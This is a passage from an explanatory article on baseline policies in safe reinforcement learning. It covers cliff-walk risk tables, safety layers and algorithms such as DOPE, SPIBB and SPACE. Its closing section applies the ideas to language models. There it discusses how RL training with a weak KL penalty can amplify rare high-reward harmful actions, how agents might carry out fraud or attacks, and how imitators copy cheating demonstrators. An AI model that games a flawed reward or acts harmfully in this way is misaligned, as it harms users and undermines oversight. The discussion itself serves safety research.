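A random walk has p = 0.5 and falls half the time. A baseline that steps the right way 80 per cent of the time falls in 5.9 per cent of cases (0.04/0.68), while one that steps the right way only 40 per cent of the time falls in 69 per cent (0.36/0.52). The last column below gives the results when the cliff and the safe ground are each ten steps away, using tenth powers instead of squares.

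| Steps in the right direction | Falls from two steps away | Falls from ten steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.9% | about one in a million |
| 55% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 69% | 98% |

A baseline can therefore make many mistakes and still be much safer than random exploration, as long as its actions are right more often than wrong. A slight tendency in either direction matters more when the way back is longer. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but repeated mistakes in one direction add up. A car that moves 1 cm left or right at random at every step is typically about 10 cm off course after 100 steps, while a car whose controller has a small steering error that moves it 0.2 cm to the left each time is 20 cm off course. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) similarly warns that an agent may do more harm by consistently following a bad policy over a long period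 than by acting randomly.

The learner also has to hand control to the baseline early enough. The 80 per cent baseline falls 1.2 per cent of the time if it takes over three steps from the cliff, but 25 per cent of the time if it takes over one step away. It is still safer than a random walk, which falls 75 per cent of the time from one step away.

*The Actor-Advisor* (2019) describes a similar task with a robot on a table. When the robot gets too close to the edge, a backup policy makes it turn until it no longer faces the edge. This policy contains no information about the robot's task. It only needs to detect the edge and turn the robot without moving it forward.

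### Why a lower average is not enough

Suppose a different baseline steps the right way 90 per cent of the time when it is two or three steps from the cliff, but always walks over the edge when it is one step away. Its designer may never have tested it that close.

| Distance from the cliff | Baseline falls | Random walk falls |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 1% | 25% |
| Two steps | 11% | 50% |
| One step | 100% | 75% |
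| Average | 37% | 50% |

The baseline has a lower average risk than random exploration, but a learner that uses it only at the last moment would be safer acting at random. Such a learner is quite plausible, because PI-SRL switches to the baseline only after the agent has left the states it knows, and the baseline's designer probably tested it mostly in ordinary states.

A better average weights each state by how often the learner hands over there. It correctly predicts the number of accidents during takeovers while the weights stay the same, but they change as the learner explores. In the parking task, for example, the baseline eventually had to steer on the side of the obstacle that it had never used. The definition therefore requires a lower risk in every state where the learner hands over.

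### Doing nothing

Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, even though it seems like the natural choice for an agent that does not know what to do. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 56 metres while braking, so a driver who first sees a stationary car from 80 metres away will hit it at about 66 km/h.

Random steering and braking at motorway speed would probably cause a crash within seconds, so stopping in the lane may still pass the test. But the stopped car remains at risk until it is moved. If the risk of a collision were 2 per cent per minute, an invented figure, the chance of a collision during a 20-minute wait for help would be 33 per cent. Stopping fails another part of Definition 7 because a stationary car doesn't return to a known situation. Pulling over to the hard shoulder is a better backup action, although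 it takes more skill.

Whether doing nothing is safe can depend on how the learner has explored so far. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how novice pilots of radio-controlled helicopters fly low enough to land safely by switching off the machine. Switching off is then a good baseline that anyone can carry out, but it would wreck the helicopter at 20 metres. Some methods avoid this problem by assuming an emergency stop that works in any state and in effect stops time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this assumption restrictive in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

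### Cautious actions that lead into a trap

A skier who always takes the gentlest slope is unlikely to fall, but may end up in a valley with no lift. García and Fernández's survey mentions such traps as a danger of random exploration, but a cautious baseline can lead into them too. Their definition of an error state requires damage, so a skier who is stuck but unhurt is not in an error state.

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety covers traps. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can still get home with probability at least δ. If δ is 0.95, a slope that leaves the skier stranded one time in ten is not safe enough, however gentle it is. Most guarantees for exploration algorithms don't apply to physical machines, because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a crashed helicopter can't take off again.

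*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024) describes a simulation in which a robot had learned, in a virtual copy of its world, to avoid a place called location 20. Its emergency actions for that place therefore received little training and amounted to staying there. The actual robot rarely entered location 20, but when it did, it got stuck and earned almost no reward. Nothing was damaged, so the robot had a risk of zero in García and Fernández's sense, yet random moves would presumably have taken it out eventually. The remedy was a rule that redirects the robot when it spends too long in a place that the virtual robot almost never visits.

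*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that permanent mistakes are a fundamental problem for learning agents and won't disappear as the technology improves. It proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, who then has to know where the traps are.

### Baselines that are wrong with confidence

A baseline is most dangerous when it acts decisively in a state its designer did not anticipate. In normal flight, pulling up an aircraft's nose makes it climb. If the wings have stalled because the nose is already too high, pulling up makes the aircraft lose more height. An automatic controller designed only for normal flight would keep pulling up as the aircraft fell, whereas random movements would push the nose down some of the time. This case is like the bottom row of the cliff table, except that the controller might choose the right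 direction 0 per cent of the time instead of 40.

Because such a controller gives no warning, the test has to cover the states where the controller will take over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) varies the quality of the recovery policy between simulated tasks, with a strong one for a runner that moves in a plane and a weaker one for a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. The second task tests whether an extra term in the learner's training can compensate for an unreliable recovery policy. The learner also earns no reward for movement while the recovery policy is in control, so it has a reason to avoid situations where it needs rescuing.

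### When random actions are acceptable

If random actions never caused serious harm, there would be little reason to compare a baseline with them. In simulation they cause none, and they can provide useful data. Dalal and colleagues used such data to build a safety layer, a short calculation that corrects an agent's actions before it carries them out. For each limit, a small neural network learns how strongly an action a in state s affects the quantity c that has to stay within it:

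c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where s′ is the next state and g(s) is the network's output. If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back within the limit. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and g is 0.1. An action of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5.

Dalal and colleagues trained these networks on 1,000 episodes of purely random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent kept a ball near a moving target inside a box, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. The agent then learned each task ten times with the safety layer in place. In the test episodes during learning, the ball and the spaceship never broke a limit. Without the layer, they often broke limits, even with a penalty for coming close to a wall. In the spaceship tasks, only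 the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

The random actions were useful because they were varied. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, the networks' predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer worked less well. Data from a baseline policy may have the same weakness, because a safe policy rarely takes the actions that the layer has to correct.

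The count of zero violations leaves out the 1,000 random episodes, each of which ended early if the ball or spaceship crossed a limit, so it does not show that random exploration is safe outside a simulator. For a real machine, Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a limit stricter than the dangerous one and having a conservative backup policy take over when the machine reaches the stricter limit. Suppose computers in a data centre fail at 40 °C and the backup takes over at 30 °C. If the temperature can rise by at most 1 °C per minute and the backup needs five minutes to reverse the rise, the temperature stays below 36 °C whatever the learner does before the handover. Random actions are acceptable here only because a baseline that is much better than random is ready to take over.

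The method also depends on actions having short-term consequences. Dalal and colleagues left a small gap before each wall so that the layer could start correcting a few steps early. In the corridor, the gap was 5 per cent of the distance between the walls. A loaded tanker that needs several kilometres to stop can already be unable to avoid a rock while its distance from the rock is still within the limit.

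### A low bar

A baseline can be safer than random exploration and still be dangerous. The 80 per cent baseline at the cliff has less than an eighth of the random walk's risk, but a 5.9 per cent chance of death would be unacceptable for a person crossing a mountain. How safe a baseline must be to meet the condition depends on the task. Random controls soon crash a hovering helicopter, so a policy that stays in the air for a few minutes before crashing might meet it. Random steering in an empty field rarely damages anything, so even a good driver may be only slightly safer.

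Wendl and colleagues set a far stricter requirement, which also limits how much harm the baseline may cause, as a comparison with random actions cannot. The baseline's expected total cost, where cost measures harm or danger, must stay within a fixed budget under every version of the dynamics that the available knowledge allows.

Being safer than random exploration is a low bar, but it is useful for rejecting baselines that would add danger in the states where the learner needs help. Meeting it is weak evidence that a machine is safe enough to use. A learner can sometimes cope with a baseline that isn't perfectly safe, as PI-SRL did when it started from policies that crashed, and some later methods accept baselines that break the task's constraints.

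### Checking the condition without causing accidents

The direct way to compare the risks of the baseline and random exploration is to run both and count the accidents. However, it's often possible to show that the baseline is safer without measuring either risk exactly, and this takes fewer trials when random exploration is more dangerous. If random actions are known to cause a fall half the time, five takeovers by the baseline without a fall are enough, because a policy with a 50 per cent risk would get through all five without a fall only 3 per cent of the time. If random actions cause an accident in one takeover out of 1,000, the same method needs about 3,000 takeovers without an accident.

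A common rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without an accident, the risk per trial is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. At the medium exploration setting, García and Fernández's helicopter completed ten runs of 5,000 episodes without a crash. If the episodes were independent, the risk of a crash per episode was below about 1 in 17,000 at that confidence level. This figure covers the learner and the baseline together and applies only to the simulator.

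Simulation can supply thousands of takeovers from the same unfamiliar states for both policies. The main difficulty is that the simulator may be wrong in just those states, and Moldovan and Abbeel show that averaging over the possibilities can make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose a robot enters a room whose door either always opens from inside or never does, with equal probability. In a model that averages the two cases, the door opens on half of all attempts, so ten attempts get the robot out 99.9 per cent of the time. The real chance is only 50 per cent, however often the robot tries. Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average model by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at every step, which lowers the estimated chance of getting out from nearly 1 to 0. This estimate is too pessimistic, but the correction never overstates the robot's safety.

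Wendl and colleagues correct their baseline's estimated cost in a similar way, adding a penalty wherever the model is uncertain so that the estimate is high where data are missing. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead train a network to deliberately overestimate how dangerous each state is. They prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training.

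How a policy is trained can also affect how strongly tests in simulation support its safety. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) calculates statistical bounds on the safety of trained policies. In both test environments, a learner that took random actions 20 per cent of the time had weaker guarantees than one trained by the paper's method. That method earned a similar reward to the others it was compared with.

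An engineer can use physics to work out where the baseline needs to be safer than random exploration. If a slow robot moves at most 5 cm between decisions and is 1 metre from the edge of a table, no sequence of 19 actions can take it over the edge, even if the actions are random. The baseline's quality becomes important only closer to the edge, where the engineer can calculate from braking distances and motor strength whether the baseline can still stop the robot in time. These calculations can establish that a baseline is safe without any trials, but only if they include every relevant force.

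**Incident records** are useful when the baseline is an existing controller or a human operator. Suppose a company's records contain 600 recoveries from unusual states and no accident. By the rule of thumb, the risk per recovery is below 0.5 per cent, provided that the records are complete and the learner will hand over control in similar states. Millions of hours of ordinary operation would be much weaker evidence about this risk, because few of those hours begin in an unusual state. The risk of random actions has to be estimated from simulation or physics, because companies don't run their machines at random and so have no records of it.

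## Stronger requirements on the baseline and the guarantees they give

A guarantee requires more of a baseline than being safer than random exploration. Some researchers call a policy safe if its expected harm stays within a set limit, while others use the word for a policy whose expected return is no lower than the baseline's.

Doing no worse than the baseline and staying within a limit on collisions are separate properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose the baseline in the parking example is the detour. The shortcut is safe in the sense that it does no worse than the detour, but its one-in-ten risk would break a limit of one collision per hundred attempts. The circling car stays within any limit on collisions but gets a lower return than the detour. Doing no worse than the baseline is therefore a reasonable definition of safety only if the return includes every harm that matters.

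### A baseline with room below the limit

*DOPE*, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, is an algorithm for tasks with a finite number of states and actions (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021). Each step has a harm score between 0 and 1, and a policy is safe if its expected total harm over an episode is at most C. The algorithm starts with a baseline whose expected total harm, C_b, is known and strictly below C. The difference C − C_b is the safety margin.

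Learning then goes as follows:

1. For the first K₀ episodes, the baseline chooses every action.
2. The algorithm estimates the costs and the dynamics from all the data so far, and works out which other dynamics would also fit the data.
3. It adds a surcharge to the estimated harm of each action and a bonus to the action's estimated performance. Both shrink as the data about that action grow.
4. It finds the policy that performs best under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data, among those whose harm, including the surcharge, is at most C. It runs this policy for one episode and goes back to step 2.

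The bonus and the favourable dynamics encourage exploration. The penalty is large enough to keep the policy within the limit, with high probability, even if the favourable dynamics are wrong.

A simple mixture shows what the safety margin does. Suppose the limit is 10 and, given the data so far, a promising new policy might cost as much as 14. The learner can't run it in every episode, but it can toss a weighted coin before each one and run the new policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 14p + C_b(1 − p), which stays within 10 if

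p ≤ (10 − C_b)/(14 − C_b).

| Baseline's expected cost | Share of episodes for a policy that may cost 14 | Share once data have lowered the 14 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | one half | four fifths |
| 9 | one fifth | one half |
| 10 | none | none |

With a baseline that costs exactly 10, the learner can't run the new policy at all until it has ruled out a cost above 10. It can gather evidence for that only where the baseline takes the same actions as the new policy. Bura and colleagues use a mixture of this kind in their proof. DOPE itself doesn't need the coin, because it searches over randomized policies, which include an equivalent of every such mixture.

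The same reasoning rules out a limit of zero. Costs can't be negative, so even a perfectly safe baseline leaves no margin below that limit. The guarantee therefore requires a limit that permits some expected harm.

Bura and colleagues measure learning by its *regret*, the total performance lost over K episodes compared with running the best safe policy from the start. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they proved that with high probability every policy DOPE runs is safe and, when K is large, the regret is at most of the order of

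S·H³·√(A·K) / (C − C_b),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Four times as many episodes double this bound, so the average loss per episode halves. If the margin shrinks from 4 to 1, the bound becomes four times larger. The number of baseline-only episodes, K₀, depends on the square of the margin, so its bound becomes 16 times larger. This first phase is necessary because the surcharge is so high at the start that even the baseline's estimated cost can exceed the limit. DOPE can choose its own policies only when the surcharge on the baseline's actions has fallen below the margin.

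In one simulated test, a device played media from a buffer and could use fast delivery in at most five of ten steps on average. The baseline used only a fifth of that allowance. Over 20 runs, DOPE stayed within the limit, while an algorithm that explored without a baseline often exceeded it. An earlier method with the same baseline also stayed within the limit, but it was so cautious that it ran the baseline for long periods. Bura and colleagues also tried baselines with smaller margins and found slightly lower regret, although the bound suggests regret should be higher. The bound describes the worst case, and a baseline with a smaller margin probably loses less performance in each episode it controls.

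The limit applies to the expected cost, so single episodes can exceed it. In the coin example with a baseline cost of 6, if the new policy's true cost is 14, half the episodes cost 14 and the other half cost 6, so the average is exactly 10. Bura and colleagues warn that a system could spend a small fraction of its time in damaging states, which might be unacceptable in a power grid, for example.

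### Comparing both policies under the same assumptions

A company that wants to improve on its current policy may have only recordings of that policy and no permission to experiment. It can estimate the dynamics from the recordings, but the estimate will be poor for actions it rarely took. A cautious test would accept a new policy only if its lowest return under any dynamics that fit the data is higher than the baseline's highest return under any such dynamics.

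*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that this test can reject an obvious improvement. Suppose both policies pass through a state with an uncertain outcome, worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy also earns 1 more than the baseline in a state where there is little uncertainty. The baseline returns 10 or −10, and the new policy returns 11 or −9. The test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in either case. Even the baseline would fail the test against itself, because its worst return, −10, is below its best.

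Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies under the same dynamics. Let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π if the dynamics are m. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over m of [J(π, m) − J(π_b, m)],

where π_b is the baseline and m ranges over all dynamics within a known error of the estimate. This is called minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. It can't do worse than the baseline as long as the true dynamics are among those considered.

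Earlier methods accepted or rejected a new policy as a whole. Here the program can combine the new policy with the baseline state by state, improving on the baseline where the estimate is accurate and following it elsewhere. Sometimes the best combination has to choose between actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline under one version of the dynamics and nothing under another, while a second action gains nothing under the first version and 1 under the other. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time gains 0.5 on average under both versions.

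The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. For a single policy, a program can find the worst dynamics by working backwards and picking the worst outcome in each state. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies, because an outcome that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline. Whether it widens the gap depends on the outcomes in other states. If each of 50 states has two possible versions of its dynamics, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

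Petrik and colleagues proved the hardness by translating the satisfiability problem into this one. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and it has no known fast general solution. Even finding the worst dynamics for one fixed new policy is NP-hard.

The problem becomes manageable if the program knows exactly what happens after each of the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, so the program only has to work out the new policy's worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge, on the grounds that the baseline usually produced the data. They tested it on a simulated battery that buys and sells electricity, with a baseline that distinguished only three price levels instead of ten. In most cases, it improved on this baseline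 more than the other methods did.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out a weakness in that approximation. If the baseline takes each available action at least some of the time, the assumption removes all uncertainty, and the algorithm treats its estimates as exact. Their method, SPIBB, uses a simple copying rule instead.

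SPIBB counts how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the recordings. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, the new policy must take that action with exactly the baseline's probability. The rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated return among those that occur often enough. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions in one state:

| Action | Estimated return | Seen at least N times | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
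|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average estimated return | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

An ordinary learner would always take action 4, whose high estimate may come from one or two lucky outcomes. SPIBB keeps actions 1 and 4 at the baseline's probabilities and moves the 0.4 from action 2 to action 3. The looser variant can also lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it drops action 1.

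The guarantee for SPIBB is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's:

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − D.

V is the largest possible size of the return, γ is the discount factor, and D is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. A higher N reduces the first term because the program changes the policy only where the data contains more examples. It also leaves less room for improvement, because more of the new policy is copied from the baseline.

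The bound is very loose. Laroche and colleagues ran one test on a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, so the bound allows a shortfall far larger than any possible return. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require N to be about 33 million. The proof shows that copying works in principle, but the evidence that it works with realistic amounts of data comes from experiments.

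Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times with new recordings and averaged the returns of the worst 1 per cent of runs. The baseline's return was 0.4 and the optimal policy's was 0.6. Ordinary learning from the recordings sometimes produced terrible policies even with a lot of data, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the estimates for those actions remained unreliable. Even in its worst runs, SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline, except that it fell slightly short when N was low and there were only ten recorded episodes. The looser variant did even better, although it has no proof of safety.

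How much SPIBB helps depends on the quality of the baseline. On randomly generated tasks with a baseline only slightly better than random, ordinary learning was safe and improved faster, because almost any change was an improvement. With a baseline close to optimal, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB methods to be safe. They also ran the grid test with recordings from a random policy, although the proof requires data collected by the baseline. SPIBB still did better than the alternatives but was no longer completely safe with small N and 20 or fewer recorded episodes.

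### A limited shortfall during learning

SPIBB never collects new data, so it can't test whether a rare action is good. *Conservative exploration* lets the learner try rare actions as long as its total reward never falls more than a fixed fraction α below what the baseline would have earned in the same time.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode, α is 5 per cent, and an untested policy might earn nothing. After 19 episodes with the baseline, the learner has earned 1,900. The requirement after 20 episodes is 0.95 × 2,000 = 1,900, so the learner can try the untested policy for one episode. If the trial earns 120, the total of 2,020 is above the 1,995 required after the next episode, and the learner can try again immediately. If the trial earns nothing, the learner has to run the baseline for another 19 episodes first.

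Ordinary episodes can therefore offset a complete failure. That is acceptable for a shop testing prices, but 19 good helicopter flights don't make up for a crash. The learner also needs an accurate estimate of the baseline's average return. If the estimate is 90 and the true value is 100, the learner will accept an average of 85.5, which is 14.5 per cent below the baseline instead of 5.

### When the baseline or its cost is unknown

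SPIBB needs the baseline's probability for every action it copies, which the data may not include. Medical records, for example, show what doctors did but not the rule they followed. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the probabilities from the recorded actions. If doctors chose a treatment in 30 of the 40 recorded cases of a condition, its estimated probability is 0.75.

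The estimate makes the guarantee weaker. With n recorded episodes and rewards of size at most R, the permitted shortfall grows by

(2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′))/(2n)),

and the probability that the guarantee fails rises by 2δ′. Four times as many recordings halve the extra shortfall. In experiments, Simão and colleagues found that SPIBB lost little performance when it used estimated probabilities instead of the true ones.

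They also applied their method to Soft-SPIBB, an earlier algorithm by Nadjahi and colleagues that relaxes the copying rule. It lets the new policy change the probability of any action, but weights each change by the uncertainty about that action and limits the weighted total in each state. A rare action can become a little more likely, which SPIBB forbids. The proven guarantee is looser, but in Nadjahi and colleagues' tests the algorithm safely found better policies.

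DOPE instead needs the baseline's expected cost, and the learner can exceed the limit if that figure is too low. If a designer reports a cost of 6 when the baseline really costs 9, the learner in the coin example is allowed to run the new policy half the time. The expected cost could then reach (14 + 9)/2 = 11.5, above the limit of 10. Wendl and colleagues avoid the need for an exact figure by deliberately overestimating costs, but their baseline has to be more cautious to stay within the budget under all plausible dynamics.

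### A baseline that breaks the constraints

Yang and colleagues object to requiring a safe baseline, because a baseline may not satisfy the constraints of a new task. They compare the learner to a driver in an unfamiliar vehicle, who relies on existing skills but adapts them cautiously. In their view, a baseline can provide useful information about how to do a task even if it violates the constraints, and a separate mechanism should keep the learner safe.

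They also criticise two common ways of using a baseline. A learner can start from a copy of the baseline and improve it, or it can earn extra reward for imitating the baseline. Neither method ensures that the learner satisfies the constraints in every episode, and a learner that starts from a baseline whose actions barely vary may never explore.

Their algorithm, SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration), repeats three steps:

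1. It changes the current policy slightly to increase the expected reward.
2. If the result is too far from the baseline, it moves to the nearest policy within an allowed distance.
3. If that policy's expected cost is above the limit, it moves to the nearest policy within the limit.

The constraint comes last, so it takes priority over staying close to the baseline. The allowed distance starts small and grows whenever the latest policy has a higher cost or a lower reward than the one before. In the experiments, the increase was a constant times the squared difference between the learner's cost and the cost limit. With a limit of 5, a cost of 9 and a constant of 0.1, the allowed distance grows by 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. Increasing the distance prevents a bad baseline from holding the learner in a region where no policy satisfies the constraint.

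Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks:

- collecting green apples while picking up only a limited number of red ones
- moving in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area
- controlling traffic lights, none of which may stay red for more than seven seconds
- steering automated cars through a bottleneck without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds
- racing a car while braking at most five times

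Some baselines had almost no cost, some were close to the limit, and some exceeded it. SPACE learned to race from a baseline that came from a human's recorded driving and earned too little reward to solve the task. Yang and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, SPACE had 10 times fewer constraint violations and earned 40 per cent more reward than the best existing methods. In the circle task, letting the allowed distance grow gave 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed. SPACE earned less reward than a competing method in the traffic-light task, but that method never found a policy that satisfied the constraint.

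The kind of baseline affected the speed of learning. In the apple and circle tasks, a baseline that broke the constraint but earned more reward helped most at the start, while a cautious one led to faster progress later. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a baseline can be useful even if it breaks the constraint.

The size of SPACE's advantage is less certain. Two of the competing methods were supposed to imitate the baseline gradually less. Their published rule raises the weight on imitation to a power between 0 and 1 at each update, which leaves the stated weight of 1 unchanged. If the experiments followed that rule, these methods imitated the baseline just as strongly throughout training, and the comparison favours SPACE.

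SPACE has ten times fewer violations, but it also doesn't eliminate them. It has to estimate the cost of its policies by running them, and its third step relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The convergence proof assumes that the permitted policies form a convex set, which needn't be true for neural networks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the allowed distance might never grow enough to include the best policy. They suggest running the algorithm again with the learned policy as the new baseline.

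Bura and colleagues, by contrast, consider a known safe policy necessary if the learner has to satisfy the constraint in every episode. SPACE doesn't contradict this, because it breaks constraints while it learns. Whether the baseline must be safe depends on whether early violations are acceptable. Braking more often than allowed in a racing game does no damage, but if a violation would crash a helicopter, the learner needs a baseline that is safe from the first episode. A baseline that breaks the constraints also can't supply backup actions.

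### What each approach needs from the baseline

García and Fernández's Definition 7 doesn't require a known cost, a known return or a margin below a limit, so none of the guarantees in this table apply to PI-SRL.

| Approach | What the baseline must provide | What the learner gets | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE | a known expected cost strictly below the limit | expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | without a margin, the learner may never explore; with an understated cost, it can break the limit |
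| Robust baseline regret | known action choices and recordings with a reliable error estimate | a return no lower than the baseline's | the new policy can be worse if the true dynamics lie outside the estimated range |
| SPIBB | known action probabilities and recordings of its own behaviour | a return at most ζ below the baseline's, with high probability | the proof no longer applies, and tests with few random recordings were not fully safe |
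| Conservative exploration | a known return | a total reward at most a share α below the baseline's | the real shortfall can exceed α |
| SPACE | useful hints about the task, but not safety | fewer violations in tests, but no guarantee for each episode | a poor baseline can slow learning or keep the best policy out of reach |

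## Baseline policies in the training of language models and agents

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested giving an advanced reinforcement learner a baseline policy made from demonstrations. If the learner then needed more practice, its designers could limit how far it explored away from the baseline. Developers of language models now work in roughly this way. They first train a model to imitate human text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way, and argue that the penalty is a weak protection.

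### How a language model becomes a baseline

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of human text. This is behavioural cloning, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator. Developers usually then train the model on demonstrations of the task itself, such as good answers to questions. A frozen copy of the trained model is the baseline policy.

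In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, so some of what it writes has effects outside the conversation.

The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the policy π in training and the baseline β:

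KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the baseline gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. Over a whole answer, the expected divergences of the individual tokens add up. Training then maximises the expected reward minus c times the divergence, where c sets the strength of the penalty.

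For a single choice, the policy that maximises this quantity multiplies each baseline probability by e^(r/c), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an action has a baseline probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while all other actions have a reward of 0. Its probability rises to about 2 per cent with c = 0.1 and to 99.8 per cent with c = 0.05. Cohen and colleagues found this sensitivity when they tried a fixed penalty per token. Once their learner found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented any improvement.

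KL divergence has one property that helps with safety, which is that it is infinite for any policy that takes an action to which the baseline gives a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which depends only on the differences between probabilities, would be a worse choice. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the baseline is perfectly trustworthy, which defeats the purpose of the limit when the reward is flawed.

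### Exploration by sampling

Unlike an epsilon-greedy learner, which sometimes picks actions uniformly at random, a language model explores by sampling from its own probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniformly random choices would produce a particular ten-token command about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A model trained on many such commands might produce it once in a thousand attempts when the command is appropriate.

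Training by trial and error would be hopeless if the model didn't start from a competent baseline policy, but this also means that its experiments are mostly competent. Random tokens on a command line usually produce an error message, while a model that tries something harmful is likely to try a version that works.

The number of attempts also matters, because a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts. If it then earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. PI-SRL's variations differ only slightly from stored actions, but two token sequences can be about equally likely under a language model and have completely different effects. For example, one might copy a folder and the other delete it.

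### A capable baseline is easier to find than a safe one

García and Fernández claim that a suboptimal policy is often easier to obtain than an optimal one, and this holds up well for language models and agents. Nobody knows the optimal policy for writing software or answering medical questions, but people have already written demonstrations of these tasks for a model to imitate. Training a strong imitator from scratch takes a great deal of computing, although anyone can reuse a released one, as Cohen and colleagues did with Mixtral.

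A safe baseline is harder to find for agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models and found that they still behaved unsafely when given tools. The requests were not malicious, and refusing them was not the right response. For example, when a request involved sending out firefighters, doing nothing could be among the least safe responses.

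The researchers therefore gave the models further safety training for agents and then trained them to be helpful. After the second stage, the models kept 84 per cent of the gain in safety. For example, a safety score that rose from 40 to 90 in the first stage would have ended at 82. This is encouraging for learning from a safe baseline, because later training for a different goal removed only a small part of the gain. It does not show that the gain would survive training that directly rewards unsafe actions.

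### Where the baseline lacks coverage

A baseline language model also cannot show the right action in every state, and its gaps are harder to notice because it gives probabilities for the next token after any text. Its output has no equivalent of PI-SRL's unknown state, even when the text is far from anything in its training data and the probabilities are guesses. Human text probably also covers finished work far more than dead ends and sensible decisions to give up. An agent that works for hours adds thousands of its own steps to the text it reads, so small errors can compound, as they did for the policy that copied a driver.

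The usual training method does not address these gaps. Under Definition 7, a baseline must both demonstrate the task and supply backup actions, but the frozen copy of a language model only demonstrates the task. Reinforcement learning uses the copy to compute the penalty, never to act in place of the model being trained.

### Safer than random?

The condition that a baseline must be safer than random exploration does not fit agents that work on computers. Random tokens are nearly harmless there, but a language model can carry out a fraud or an attack. Taken literally, the condition therefore rules out a language model as the baseline. However, random exploration would never complete a task, so nobody would consider it as an alternative.

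An imitator's safety depends partly on the people it imitates. Its training text comes from demonstrators of every kind, including people who write malicious software or boast of cheating in exams. If one writer in 10,000 would respond to a situation by cheating, a perfect imitator would cheat in one attempt out of 10,000. Choosing the demonstrators more carefully reduces this problem, but Cohen and colleagues' criticism applies even when every demonstrator is trustworthy.

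### An imitator does things its demonstrator never would

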